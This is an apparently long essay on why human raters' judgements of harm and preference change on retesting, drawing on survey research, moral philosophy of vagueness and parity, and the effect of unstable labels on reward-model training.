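If strained raters supply a fifth of the labels and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to prefer the comforting reply, the overall chance of that preference rises by 3 points, from 50% to 53%. Collecting more labels under the same conditions doesn't remove the shift. A reward model that fitted these labels exactly would score the comforting reply 0.12 higher than it would without the shift, and further training could magnify this advantage.

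A dataset is also less informative when its raters share conditions. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and the correlation between answers from people in the same group is 0.1, the 1,000 raters provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose these values as illustrations because nobody has measured them among people who compare AI replies. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderators and safety labellers.

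The hypothesis most directly predicts that a rater's preference for unconditional support grows with exposure to distressing material. Testing this requires rating histories that companies keep private. A change within a session, or a simultaneous change among raters at the same contractor, would also support the hypothesis. Stable labels would count against it if the topics, models and instructions had also stayed the same.

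Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a pilot study that would put 200 prompts to three versions of Tulu 3 8B, an open language model, saved at successive stages of training, and measure how quickly and strongly each version offers emotional support. The pilot wouldn't involve raters, and its "test-retest" step would ask the models the same questions again. They make clear that the pilot can test whether their measurements work, but not whether strained raters caused anything.

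An ordinary retest of raters could miss this problem too. A rater who is under the same strain in both weeks may give the same answers both times and look reliable. Researchers would need to compare her answers under different conditions, such as before and after a week of labelling violent material. *PluriHarms* would allow a more modest check. It showed each participant the prompts in a different random order, so if the researchers recorded the order, they could see whether scores drift during the task.

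### What safety benchmarks report

*PluriHarms* reports how much scores for each prompt vary between people, and treats the disagreement as a sign of differing values. Participants gave an average of 92.0 to three clearly harmful prompts and 6.6 to three harmless ones, which is some evidence that they were reading the prompts. But people can rate such prompts consistently and still change their minds about the borderline ones that make up most of the benchmark, as the pathologists did with borderline slides.

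Participants' backgrounds and values, the content of the prompts, and combinations of these together explained about 30% of the variation in scores. The rest may include lasting personal views, features of the prompts that the analysis missed, and scores that would have been different on another day. With only one score per person per prompt, nobody can tell how much each of these contributes.

Other recent work also lacks repeated ratings of harm. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* relies on a single round of labels, and the repeated ratings in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* didn't concern harm. Ghafouri and colleagues say they used PRISM and *PluriHarms* because the more widely used feedback datasets lack the repeated items needed to measure instability.

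Repeating some items needn't cost much. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 project. *PluriHarms* paid $15 an hour, and having each of its 100 participants repeat 15 items in the same session would have added roughly $160 in wages. Bringing people back two weeks later would cost more, and some wouldn't return, but it would also show how ratings change from one day to another.

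Fifteen repeats per rater are too few to measure how stable one person's ratings are. If a rater would match her own earlier verdict 75% of the time in the long run, her measured rate would typically be off by about 11 percentage points. But 100 raters would give 1,500 repeats, enough to estimate the stability of the whole dataset to within a few points.

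## Separating error, missing opinions and divided opinions

A retest shows how often people change their answers, but not why. Voters' answers to policy questions also change from one interview to the next, and political scientists have argued since the 1960s about whether this is because opinion polls measure real opinions badly or because many voters have no opinion to measure.

### Answers without opinions

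Philip Converse, an American political scientist, started the argument in 1964. *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981) describes Converse's data, which came from interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. People's answers on policy two years apart correlated at only 0.3 to 0.5.

Converse doubted that so many people had really changed their minds. Overall support for each policy had barely moved, so almost equal numbers of people would have had to switch in each direction. Answers given four years apart also matched about as well as answers given two years apart, whereas real changes should have built up over time.

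Converse proposed that the public consists of two groups: people who have a fixed opinion and always give it, and people who have no opinion but answer anyway, out of politeness or to hide their ignorance, and choose more or less at random. He called the second group's answers non-attitudes. On the most abstract question, about the roles of government and private companies in housing and electric power, he put about 80% of the public in the group without opinions.

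To test this idea, he divided people by their first two answers. If the idea was right, anyone who had changed sides had been guessing, so their second answer should not predict their third. People who had repeated their answer would be a mixture of those with real opinions and those who had made the same guess twice. The third round of answers fitted these predictions almost perfectly on the housing and power question, and fairly closely on the others.

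A good fit on this test shows that there was little lasting change, but it doesn't show that the people who switched had no opinions. If a question has two possible answers, somebody whose first two answers differ must match one of them the third time. If nothing has changed between the interviews, they are equally likely to match either. This is true both of people who guess every time and of people who have a firm view but gave the wrong answer once by accident.

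Smith objects instead that the idea of a non-attitude is vague. It seems to cover both people who have never heard of an issue and people who understand it and form a sincere view on the spot. He thinks answers lie on a continuum between the two. But he also cites better evidence that some people answer without having an opinion. When interviewers offer "don't know" as an answer, the share of people who choose it typically rises by 20 to 25 percentage points. In a 1978 experiment, 4.7% of people declined to place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative when nobody mentioned "don't know", and 22.4% declined when it was offered.

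### Vague questions

Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, reanalysed the same interviews and blamed the questions for people's inconsistent answers. In his model, everyone has a definite opinion, but the questions and response categories are vague, so people's recorded answers scatter around their opinions. When Achen estimated this scatter and corrected for it, nearly all of the inconsistency disappeared. He also found that different kinds of people understood the questions about equally well, which counts against the idea that a large uninformed group was guessing.

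A simple version of the correction divides the correlation between answers at two sittings by the reliability of the question. If both are 0.4, the corrected correlation is 1, and opinions look perfectly stable. But a question can have a reliability of 0.4 because everyone's answers scatter, or because some people give the same answer each time and the rest guess. The correction gives the same result in both cases, so it cannot show that everyone has a definite opinion.

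Still, unstable answers don't always come from missing opinions. *Reliability of survey data* notes that researchers have found substantial error in answers about many subjects other than attitudes. The pathologists who reread their own slides are a similar example.

### Conflicting considerations

Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, reject both explanations. They complain that "error" often makes up half or more of the variance in answers to attitude questions, yet the word is little more than a name for unexplained variance.

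Zaller and Feldman argue that most people have reasons, which they call considerations, for favouring each side of most issues. When people answer a question, they average the considerations that come to mind at that moment. Which ones come to mind depends partly on chance, although people are more likely to think of those they have thought about recently. Suppose 80% of somebody's considerations favour the liberal side of an issue, and she answers from the first one she thinks of. She will give the liberal answer 80% of the time, and she will look inconsistent even though her views have not changed.

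One interviewee, a teacher, emphatically favoured more government spending in May because the country's schools were in crisis. In June the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and did not mention schools.

The teacher took part in a 1987 study in which 457 people answered questions on job guarantees, government services and aid to black Americans, and 360 of them took part again a month later. Half of the participants answered each question and immediately afterwards said what had been on their minds, while the other half discussed the question before answering. Zaller and Feldman looked for signs of ambivalence, such as remarks on both sides or open hesitation. They found at least one sign in 36% to 48% of the people who spoke after answering, depending on the question, and in about 75% of those who spoke first.

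Among people who spoke after answering, those whose remarks in the two interviews all pointed the same way repeated their answer 87% to 96% of the time, compared with 50% to 59% for those whose remarks were evenly balanced. Some of this difference would appear anyway, because people who have just switched sides will give reasons for their new answer. This is less of a problem for people who spoke before answering, and the difference among them was also smaller (73% to 88%, against 54% to 63%).

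Signs of ambivalence in a single interview hardly predicted whether a person would change their answer. Zaller and Feldman suggest that once people start thinking about one side of an issue, they overlook the other, as the teacher seems to have done. If so, researchers can't identify ambivalent people by interviewing them once.

The theory predicted that people who discussed a question first would recall more considerations and give steadier answers, but their test-retest correlations were lower in eight of nine comparisons. This may be because only the people who answered straight away had an explicit option to say that they weren't interested in the issue. Among the least informed participants, 38% of those who answered straight away gave no opinion, compared with 4% of those who talked first. The group that talked first therefore included many people who would have given no opinion if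 offered that option, which alone could have made its answers less stable.

Researchers also disagree about priming, in which an earlier question or news report affects later answers. The effect looks like good evidence that people answer from whatever is on their minds, but *Decomposing Public Opinion* (Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan, 2018) points out that some researchers think many of these cues work by giving people new information.

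The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference when asked for one, from whatever seems relevant, rather than drawing on a complete set they already have. Ghafouri and colleagues, who apply his work to AI training, give the example of people who choose A over B but then rate B higher on a numerical scale. Similarly, Landy's students judged killings differently in a matching task than in choices and ratings.

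Slovic's account overlaps with Zaller and Feldman's, but their predictions can differ in the long run. In Zaller and Feldman's account, someone with a fixed mix of considerations has a lasting tendency towards one side. If she instead constructs her preference each time, as Slovic describes, she may favour one side whenever she chooses between options and the other whenever she scores them.

### Randomness in choosing

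In *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, Jenke and King (2026) asked people the same questions twice in one online survey, with other questions in between. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23.0% of people changed their answer. The two answers were only moments apart, so new information or a different mood can hardly explain the changes. The crowdworkers who labelled hateful comments changed 25.5% of their labels over two to eight weeks. The tasks were very different, but the similar rates suggest that much of the instability in a two-week retest might also appear within an hour.

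Jenke and King then tested the older explanations. Improving the wording of four questions made no significant difference to how often people changed their answers. They also placed an identical question just before the one being tested, both times it was asked. This should have brought the same considerations to mind each time, but it didn't make answers more stable either. Jenke and King conclude that considerations are not a major cause of the changes. But the repeated question controlled only one of the many considerations that might come to mind.

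They think people choose partly at random even when they know which option is better for them. In one experiment, participants learned that candidate A had a three-in-four chance of being the better one, and then voted in four contests. Nothing else distinguished the candidates, so the best policy was to choose A every time, but 45% of people did not. Across eight versions of the experiment, the average share who did not was 50.5%. If somebody picks an option with probability p each time, two of their answers will differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is about 25% when p is 0.85.

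These experiments may overstate the randomness. A person who votes for A three times and B once may be spreading her votes on purpose, which would be a mistaken strategy rather than a random choice. It is also unclear how far the result applies to judgements of harm, where nobody tells raters the odds that a post is harmful.

Jenke and King's other findings are more useful for people who collect labels. When participants had only two seconds per question, about half changed their answer, as if they had tossed coins. With six seconds, 26% did. People who said they were not at all preoccupied with their own worries changed their answers 21% of the time, and the rate was 13 percentage points higher among people who said they were very preoccupied. Some instability is therefore avoidable, but a good deal remains when people have plenty of time.

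### What each explanation predicts

Real change of mind is a further possibility, and one that Converse and his critics mostly set aside. The explanations lead to different expectations about harm judgements:

| Explanation | Asking again | Difficult cases | Changing the wording | Time to reflect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error around a settled view | Answers scatter around one verdict | More changes near the person's dividing line | Clearer wording reduces changes | Little effect, except fewer slips |
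| No opinion | No tendency towards either verdict | Frequent changes even on easy cases | Any cue may tip the answer | No hidden view to find, though one may form |
| Conflicting considerations | A lasting tendency, strong or weak | More changes where both sides have good reasons | Cues shift answers in a predictable direction | Steadier answers, if more reasons come to mind |
| Constructed preference | Steady only if the form of the question stays the same | More changes where people must make trade-offs | A new form of question can reverse the answer | May change what the answer depends on |
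| Real change of mind | The new answer lasts | Changes follow new facts or arguments | Little effect | More changes, and they last |

Randomness in choosing has nearly the same consequences as error around a settled view, except that clearer wording would not help much.

### Heise's three-wave method

In 1969 the sociologist David Heise published a way to separate lasting changes from temporary ones, using three sittings. Valera, in *Two Path Analytic Models of Test-Retest Reliability*, explains how it works. Let r₁₂ be the correlation between the first and second sittings, r₂₃ the correlation between the second and third, and r₁₃ the correlation between the first and third. Then:

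reliability = r₁₂ × r₂₃ / r₁₃

stability over the whole period = r₁₃² / (r₁₂ × r₂₃)

Stability here means the correlation between people's true scores (their scores with error removed) at the first and third sittings. The method works because temporary error lowers all three correlations equally, while lasting change lowers r₁₃ the most, since it has had the longest time to build up.

Valera gave 74 adults a test of knowledge before a course on natural family planning, straight after it, and again six months later. The three correlations were about 0.59 (r₁₂), 0.50 (r₂₃) and 0.30 (r₁₃). Reliability was therefore 0.59 × 0.50 / 0.30, or 0.98, and stability was 0.30² / (0.59 × 0.50), or 0.31. The test measured people's knowledge very well, and the first correlation was only 0.59 because their knowledge had changed. With that correlation alone, a researcher might have mistaken the change for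 a poor test.

The method makes classical test theory's assumptions about error and also assumes that reliability is the same at every sitting. It further assumes that people's earlier views affect their later ones only through the views they held in between. *Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* reports that even minor violations of this last assumption can badly distort the result, and that estimates vary widely from sample to sample when stability is low. Small samples can also produce impossible estimates. When Valera tried the method on an attitude scale with 30 school students, one stability estimate was above 1, which a correlation cannot be.

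Among people who completed all three sittings, ratings of the moral dilemmas correlated at 0.67 between the first and second sittings (r₁₂) and at 0.74 between the second and third (r₂₃). If the ratings were equally spread out each time, Rehren's slope of −0.39 between successive changes implies that the correlation between the first and third sittings (r₁₃) was also about 0.67. Heise's formulas then give a reliability of 0.74 and a stability of 0.90, so people's underlying views would have shifted a little over the two weeks.

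But the same three correlations could also occur if nobody's underlying view changed and reliability was 0.60 at the first sitting and 0.74 at the other two, perhaps because the task was new to people the first time. Either way, most of the changes in people's answers were temporary, and Heise's method can't show what caused them.

### Two worlds with the same retest result

In two hypothetical worlds, raters sort requests into harmful and safe. In world A, every rater has a fixed verdict on every request but gives the opposite answer by mistake 14.6% of the time. In world B, raters have fixed verdicts on half of the requests and always give them. They have no view on the other half and answer by tossing a coin. In both worlds, half of the fixed verdicts are "harmful" and half are "safe".

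A retest gives about 75% agreement in both worlds. In world A, two answers match if both are right or both are wrong, which has probability 0.854² + 0.146² ≈ 0.75. In world B, the answers always match on the fixed half and match half the time on the rest, so they match 75% of the time overall.

A third sitting doesn't help distinguish the two worlds. Three answers to a yes-or-no question are either all the same, so all three pairs match, or split two to one, so one pair matches. If 75% of pairs match, then (3 × 0.75 − 1) / 2, or 62.5%, of the sets of three must be identical in both worlds. Heise's method also gives the same result in both, a reliability of 0.5 and a stability of 1, because the correlation between every pair of sittings is 0.5.

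The fourth answer finally separates them:

| Four answers to the same request | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 53.1% | 56.25% |
| Three to one | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Two to two | 9.4% | 18.75% |

When a rater judges the same request four times, an even split of two answers each way is rare in world A, because she has to answer against her own verdict exactly twice. Even splits are common in world B on the coin-toss requests, where three in eight sets of four answers split evenly. About 90 requests, each judged four times, would usually be enough to tell the two worlds apart.

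Real raters probably fall between Worlds A and B, with firm views on some requests and weaker tendencies on others. Suppose they have fixed verdicts on a third of requests and favour one verdict 75% of the time on the rest. Two answers still match 75% of the time, but 14.1% of sets of four answers split evenly. If two answers match 75% of the time and each answer is independent of the others, the share of even splits must be between 9.4% and 18.75%, and Worlds A and B are those two extremes.

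The count shows whether instability is spread evenly or concentrated in certain requests. A developer could use this to decide whether to collect more labels for every request or mainly for the doubtful ones. But the count doesn't show why raters' answers change. A rater who has a settled opinion but gives the wrong answer by mistake 15% of the time produces the same pattern of answers as a rater who is divided 85 to 15. To tell them apart, researchers need to change something and see how the answers respond.

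### Which explanations fit judgements of harm?

Missing opinions can't explain most of the instability in the kidney studies. People without a view would have been inconsistent on the easy pairs too, and participants hardly ever were. Some AI feedback looks more like guessing. For example, one rater gave three very different scores to the same friendly reply to "Hello".

Real change of mind explains little of what happened with the dilemmas, since most of the changes didn't last.

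Error and conflicting considerations are harder to separate. In both the kidney studies and the pathology studies, people were least consistent on borderline cases. We would expect this if considerations conflict most in those cases, but also if raters have a fixed dividing line and a small error can move a borderline case across it. Both explanations also fit the results for hateful comments, where individuals changed their labels more on comments that people disagreed about.

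The effects of wording are better evidence, because random error around a settled view pushes some answers up and others down, so it shouldn't move the average. But Landy's students judged the direct killing much more favourably overall in the matching task, and the wording of the reactor prompts in *PluriHarms* may have shifted their average scores too. So how researchers ask a question seems to shape at least some judgements of harm, as Slovic would expect.

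The questions may still have correct answers. A pathologist's attention may also shift between a worrying feature of a slide and a reassuring one, even when the slide has a correct diagnosis. Deciding whether any moral questions have no correct answer takes philosophical argument as well as retests.

On the difficult pairs in the kidney data, some people always chose the same patient and others divided their choices evenly, but each person gave ten or fewer answers, so chance could have produced much of this spread. Both research groups collected enough repeats to count how many sets of four answers split evenly and compare that count with the number expected in each of the two worlds.

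### A study that could tell them apart

A better study would ask about 400 people the same 40 questions four times, two weeks apart. Thirty would be about whether a short post or request is harmful or safe, with 20 borderline cases and ten clear ones. The other ten would be questions of fact that take similar effort, such as whether a long reply states the dose of a drug. People's answers to those ten would show how often they make errors when a question has a definite answer. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also recommend offering only two answers, because a rating just off the midpoint of a seven-point scale could reflect either a judgement or indecision.

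Half of the participants would simply repeat the task, and the researchers would count how often their four answers split evenly. If people's views stay the same, a third of the even splits should be two of one answer followed by two of the other. A larger share would suggest lasting changes of mind.

Between the second and third sittings, each person in the other half would read arguments against the verdict they had just given. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong suggest a similar experiment. Some people would return to their usual verdict regardless of the arguments, because their second answer was a slip, so the researchers would have to compare the readers with people who had read nothing. If an argument changes somebody's mind, the new verdict should last until the fourth sitting. If it only brings a consideration to mind for a while, the effect should fade. If people have settled views and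 have already weighed the argument, it should have very little effect.

After each verdict, participants would say how confident they were. Low confidence on items whose verdicts later split evenly would suggest missing opinions, while high confidence in opposite verdicts would look more like the teacher's case. Confidence alone isn't enough, because most of the pathologists were at least moderately confident about lesions that they and their colleagues often classified differently.

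A randomly chosen half of each group would also have the option to answer "undecided". If people without opinions cause most of the instability, they should take this option, and the remaining verdicts should become much steadier. People who see only one side of an issue at a time would have no reason to use it. The researchers should assign this option separately from everything else, because Zaller and Feldman changed both the time for thought and the chance to opt out in their experiment, and so could not tell which had affected the answers.

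Participants could judge a few items twice in the same sitting, as in Jenke and King's surveys, and say at the start how preoccupied they were. These small additions would help to separate momentary variation from differences between days. At a fifth sitting, they could score the items from 0 to 100 instead of choosing a verdict, which would test whether their preferences depend on the form of the question.

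Dropout would be the main practical problem. If people left at the same rate as in the larger kidney study, the researchers would need to recruit more than 1,200 people to finish with 400.

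## Whether some questions about harm have no settled answer

People's answers can waver even when a question has a correct answer, so retests alone can't show that any question about harm lacks one. Philosophers usually start from examples. *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness* (Schoenfield, 2016) describes Darryl, who is watching his two-year-old daughter in a park. He may look away for one second, but not for five minutes. It is unclear whether he may look away for 30 seconds, or for 31.

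Perhaps there is a longest time for which looking away is permissible, say 41 seconds, and nobody knows what it is. Or perhaps there is no such time, and for some lengths nothing settles whether looking away is permissible, which is called moral indeterminacy. A third possibility, parity, arises only when someone compares two options. The options are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good. All three may feel the same to the person deciding, like being unable to make up their mind.

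### Borderline cases

A word is vague if it has borderline cases. Dougherty (2013), in *Vague Value*, gives the example of saving a friend instead of some strangers. Saving the friend seems permissible if there are a few strangers and wrong if there are very many, but no exact number seems to mark the limit, and thirteen might be a borderline case. Some moral theories do not allow such cases. Schoenfield mentions a version of utilitarianism that always requires the act producing the most pleasure, with no vagueness about which act that is.

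Many philosophers trace vagueness to language. Nobody has decided exactly how little hair makes a man bald, so for some men the word's meaning doesn't settle whether they are bald. Schoenfield argues that "permissible" can't be vague in this way if moral realism is true, that is, if moral facts don't depend on what anyone thinks or says.

Schoenfield's argument involves Cheryl, who is agonising over whether it is permissible to end her pregnancy at 150 days. An anthropologist brings Cheryl detailed survey data on how her community uses the word "permissible". If small differences in usage change what the word refers to, Cheryl could settle her moral question by studying the data, which seems absurd. If the word instead refers to the same thing despite small differences in usage, its vagueness must come from the thing it refers to. Schoenfield concludes that if moral realism is true and moral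 vagueness exists, the vagueness lies in morality itself, and would remain even for people who knew everything and spoke a perfect language.

She reaches this conclusion by ruling out the alternatives, and accepts that readers who can't believe the world itself is vague may prefer to give up realism. According to Dougherty, Russ Shafer-Landau had already defended a realism in which moral properties have indeterminate boundaries. Wen tries to rescue the linguistic explanation with an account, compatible with a minimal realism, in which the reference of moral words does shift.

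The source of the vagueness affects what a definition can achieve. A childcare guideline could count anything over 30 seconds as neglect, and people who followed it would give steady answers. That removes the vagueness if it is only in the word, but if it is in morality, Darryl still has no answer to his original question.

### A sharp line that nobody can find

Timothy Williamson argues that vague words have exact boundaries, but that we can't know where they are. In his view, a man is bald if he has fewer than a certain exact number of hairs. If people had used the word "bald" slightly differently, that number would have been different, so anyone who named the right one would only have been lucky.

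Schoenfield objects that this explanation again makes the reference of "permissible" depend on fine details of usage, so Cheryl could still consult the anthropologist. Dougherty points out that a realist can instead explain our ignorance by saying that the boundary may be part of the structure of the world, like the boundary of a biological species, and that our methods may be too crude to find it.

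This view has two problems. First, a promise to arrive on time might require someone to spend up to $35.41 on a taxi, but nobody could know that exact limit and act on it. Some philosophers think that moral facts must be able to guide action. Second, a tiny difference could separate right from wrong. If an amount of pleasure is just enough to make up for a broken toe, one millisecond less would not be enough. Dougherty suggests that the line between permissible and impermissible acts would then matter less than we think.

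Neither drawback is decisive. Someone who doesn't know where the boundary is can still stay far from it, as Darryl does if he looks away for only five seconds. Hawthorne (2022), in *Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism*, argues that several recent objections to unknowable moral boundaries fail.

### The small-improvement argument

Darryl's problem involves a single scale, the number of seconds. Other hard cases involve harms of different kinds. Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability* (2022), give the example of judging whether deafness damages health more than being unable to speak does. Joseph Raz argued in 1986 that some options are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. He took this to mean that they can't be compared at all.

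The main argument for this view asks what happens when one option gets slightly better. Suppose an accident will leave a patient either deaf or unable to speak:

1. Deafness is not the worse harm, and neither is loss of speech.
2. Deafness with one day less in hospital is a lesser harm than deafness with the full stay.
3. Deafness with one day less in hospital is not a lesser harm than loss of speech.
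4. If deafness and loss of speech were equally bad, anything less bad than deafness would also be less bad than loss of speech. The shorter stay would then make deafness the lesser harm, which contradicts step 3. So the two harms are not equally bad.

Together with step 1, this means that neither harm is worse and that they are not equally bad. Raz, Derek Parfit and Ruth Chang have each made a version of this argument. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong also made one in 1985, long before he and Rehren retested people on moral dilemmas.

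The logic is sound, but steps 1 and 3 are open to doubt. People who can't say which harm is worse may just not know. Andersson and Herlitz reply that more study or expert advice wouldn't help in such cases. That makes ordinary ignorance less likely, but it doesn't rule out a fact that nobody could discover.

John Broome, in a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's book, explains such cases by vagueness alone. He compares a reddish orange with a range of colours running from pure red to bluish purple. The reds are definitely redder than the orange, and the purples are definitely less red. Because "redder" is vague, some colours in between are borderline cases of being redder than the orange. If "worse" works the same way, nothing settles whether deafness is worse than loss of speech. Step 1 is then unsettled, and the argument has not shown that neither is worse. Broome once defended a general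 principle that would rule out any explanation beyond vagueness. He now accepts that it has counterexamples but still thinks it is some evidence for his view.

### Parity

Chang, in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, accepts that in such cases neither option is better and the two are not equally good, but she says they can still be compared. She calls them "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good.

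Chang supports this with the chaining argument. If we add pain to the deafness a little at a time, the deaf patient eventually ends up in constant agony. Deafness with constant agony is clearly worse than loss of speech, so the two harms can be compared at that point. She holds that a small change of a single kind can't make two comparable things incomparable. So if we then remove the pain one step at a time, the harms must stay comparable all the way back to ordinary deafness.

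Elson (2014) objects in *Heaps and Chains* that this argument relies on the vagueness of "comparable". Reasoning of the same form would prove that a bald man has a full head of hair, since adding one hair never seems to make the difference.

On Wlodek Rabinowicz's account, two options are on a par if it is reasonable to prefer either one. If deafness and loss of speech are on a par, someone who chose deafness on Monday and loss of speech in a retest on Tuesday would not have made a mistake on either day.

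### From unstable answers to no answer

The pathologists' changing diagnoses show that a question can have a settled answer even when people keep changing theirs. People can also answer consistently when a question has no settled answer. A father whose rule is never to look away for more than 20 seconds will give the same verdict on 30 seconds every time, even if it is a borderline case. So will someone who remembers what they said last week. A whole profession could agree for years because its members had all learned the same rule.

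Instability can still be weak evidence that a question has no settled answer. Suppose people change their answers to 40% of questions that have no settled answer, and to 25% of equally difficult questions that do have one. If a fifth of these difficult questions have no settled answer, a changed answer raises the chance that a given question has none from 20% to about 29%. A repeated answer lowers it to about 17%.

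These percentages are invented, and researchers would struggle to replace them with real ones. They could measure how often people waver over difficult questions of fact, but for comparison they would need an agreed set of moral questions that have no answer, and none exists. Anyone who chose such a set would already have taken a side in the philosophical debate.

We also can't tell from the pattern of answers across cases whether the boundary is vague or sharp. Suppose nearly everyone says Darryl may look away for ten seconds, about half say he may do so for 30 seconds, and hardly anyone allows a minute. A vague boundary would produce this gradual decline, but so would a sharp one at 30 seconds if people made small errors about where it lay. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a survey of experiments, reports that the order of the questions affects verdicts on marginal cases but not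 on some others. We would expect this on either view, since even an irrelevant influence can change a verdict on a case close to the boundary.

Instability is stronger evidence that a question about harm has no settled answer if it persists when people have plenty of time, all the relevant facts and clear wording, because those conditions make several kinds of error less likely. Even then, there could still be a line between harmful and harmless that nobody can know. To rule that out, philosophers need arguments like Dougherty's about the problems that unknowable moral facts would cause us.

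### From unstable answers to untrustworthy ones

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong conclude instead that when someone's judgements conflict over time, we have no reason to trust either one without an independent way to tell which is wrong. If someone says one week that an agent should push the switch and the next week that she should not, the two verdicts can't both be correct. They compare this with a disagreement between two equally competent people, except that here both verdicts come from the same person, so neither can be dismissed as coming from a worse judge.

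They think this instability threatens several parts of moral philosophy. Many philosophers test theories by adjusting general principles and verdicts on cases until they fit together, which is impossible if the verdicts keep changing. Intuitionists hold that some moral judgements are justified without argument because a reliable process produces them, but a process that gives opposite verdicts on the same case for no reason isn't reliable. In applied ethics, a bioethicist who decides which of several COVID-19 patients should get the only ventilator might decide differently a few days later.

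In the dilemma study, 14% of repeated ratings fell on the opposite side from the first. If at least one rating in each of those pairs was wrong, at least 7% of all ratings were wrong. The true figure could be much higher, since people can be consistently wrong, but the instability alone supports only the 7% minimum. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong don't specify how reliable judgements must be, only that they should be more reliable where mistakes are more serious, just as an aeroplane must be more reliable than a skateboard. They also accept that experts might do better than their participants, although studies of philosophers give some reason for doubt.

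Their premise holds even if the question has no settled answer, because two opposite verdicts still can't both be correct. But the remedy is different, because a better judge could have avoided a mistake, while no judge could have done better if nothing settles the question.

The argument also applies more easily to verdicts than to choices. Participants in the dilemma study said what the agent should do, and if both acts were permissible, "definitely should" and "definitely should not" would both be false. Participants in the kidney studies only had to pick a patient. Someone who picks different patients on different days hasn't contradicted herself unless she thinks one of them has the stronger claim.

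### Testing for parity

The kidney studies suggest a way to test whether two options are nearly tied or on a par. Researchers could find a pair of patients between whom a participant divides her choices evenly, then add one month to the life that one of them would gain. She should choose that patient more often if the two were nearly tied, but keep dividing her choices evenly if they were on a par.

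Noise would make the difference very hard to see. Suppose the participant's comparison of the two patients varies between occasions with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the extra month is worth one point. Even if the patients were tied before, she would then choose the improved patient only 54% of the time. Researchers would need about 2,500 choices for each version of the pair to have an 80% chance of detecting the shift. If the improvement were worth 10 points, she would choose that patient 84% of the time, and researchers would need only about 26 choices for each version. But an improvement that large might also make the improved patient clearly better even if the two had been on a par.

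Noise can even produce the same pattern of judgements as parity. If the participant compared the improved patient directly with the original one, she would almost always choose the improved one, because they differ only by a month of life and any change in how much she cares about drinking or waiting time would affect both equally. So she could be sure that the month was an improvement and still have no clear preference between the improved patient and the other patient. The small-improvement argument relies on this combination of judgements, which can arise from a near-tie.

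With enough data, the most informative result would be a range of improvements that did not change her choices at all, which would favour parity. A gradual shift would fit either a near-tie or vagueness. It would fit vagueness because each improvement would leave fewer acceptable ways of weighing the patients' claims that still put the other patient first.

### Acting when nothing settles the question

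People often have to act before philosophers have settled any of this. Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, examines the problem through a man called Alpha, who cares only about himself. Alpha is about to enter a machine, and somebody called Omega will come out. It is indeterminate whether Omega will be Alpha. A broker offers to pay Omega thousands of dollars later if Alpha pays $100 now, which he would otherwise spend on a party. The outcomes are worth this much to Alpha:

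| | If Omega is Alpha | If Omega is not Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | 100 | −100 |
| Refuse | 10 | −90 |

If Alpha had an even chance of surviving, he could average each row. Investing would be worth 0 and refusing −40, so he should invest. But when it is indeterminate whether he survives, there is no such probability to use in the calculation.

One rule, which Williams calls Caprice, permits any act that is best on at least one acceptable way of settling the question, so Alpha may invest or refuse. Under a more cautious rule, which Williams takes from Isaac Levi, Alpha should compare the worst outcomes of the permitted acts and therefore refuse. Williams develops his own rule, Randomize, under which Alpha chooses arbitrarily, and the chance of each choice matches the share of acceptable ways of settling the question that favour it.

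Choosing arbitrarily is different from tossing a coin. Based on the figures in the table, a coin toss is worth 55 if Omega is Alpha and −95 if he is not. The toss is never the best option, so Caprice forbids it.

Arbitrary choices can also go wrong in combination. Suppose Alpha invests, and the broker then offers him half his money back if he cancels Omega's payment. Cancelling is the better choice if Omega is not Alpha, so Caprice seems to permit it. But Alpha would then have lost $50 for nothing, whoever Omega is. Williams concludes that each choice must limit later ones. Once Alpha has invested on the basis that he will survive, he has to keep acting on that basis. Similarly, if Darryl looks away for 40 seconds on the basis that this is permissible, he can't judge it wrong to look away for 35 seconds in the same circumstances.

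Incommensurability and parity raise the same difficulty. Andersson and Herlitz discuss Amartya Sen's rule that people may choose any option that is not worse than an alternative. Under this rule, the patient in the earlier example could choose loss of speech over deafness with the shorter hospital stay, then exchange it for deafness with the full stay. The rule permits both choices, but together they add a day in hospital with no benefit to the patient.

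Philosophers have not agreed on a rule for when people may choose an option whose permissibility is indeterminate. Williams tries to show how arbitrary choice could be rational, but doesn't try to prove that it is right. Bales (2017) offers a counterexample to two existing accounts and proposes two alternatives.

Williams's approach suggests that some instability could be reasonable. To test whether Alpha chooses arbitrarily, Williams imagines wiping Alpha's memory and giving him the same decision again. A participant in a retest who has forgotten her first answer is in a similar position. If nothing settles the question, she may have been free to answer either way both times. But her answers may still be inconsistent with each other. For example, if she allows 40 seconds one week and forbids 35 the next, no single limit matches both answers.

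## What unstable labels do to training and test scores

Developers train a reward model on the verdict a rater gave at the time, so a verdict the rater would have reversed a week later counts as much as a stable one. How much this matters depends largely on whether such changes are random or tend to go in one direction.

### Random flips

Suppose 95% of raters have a settled preference for reply A over reply B, but every rater gives the opposite of her settled answer 15% of the time. That flip rate is realistic. Someone who flips 15% of her labels at random repeats 74.5% of them in a retest, the same figure as in the hate speech experiment. The share of labels that favour A is then:

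0.95 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.815

If a share p of labels favours A, the Bradley-Terry formula gives A's score a lead of ln(p / (1 − p)) over B's. Flips shrink this lead:

| Settled preferences for A | Labels for A after 15% flips | Lead without flips | Lead with flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57% | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| 80% | 71% | 1.39 | 0.90 |
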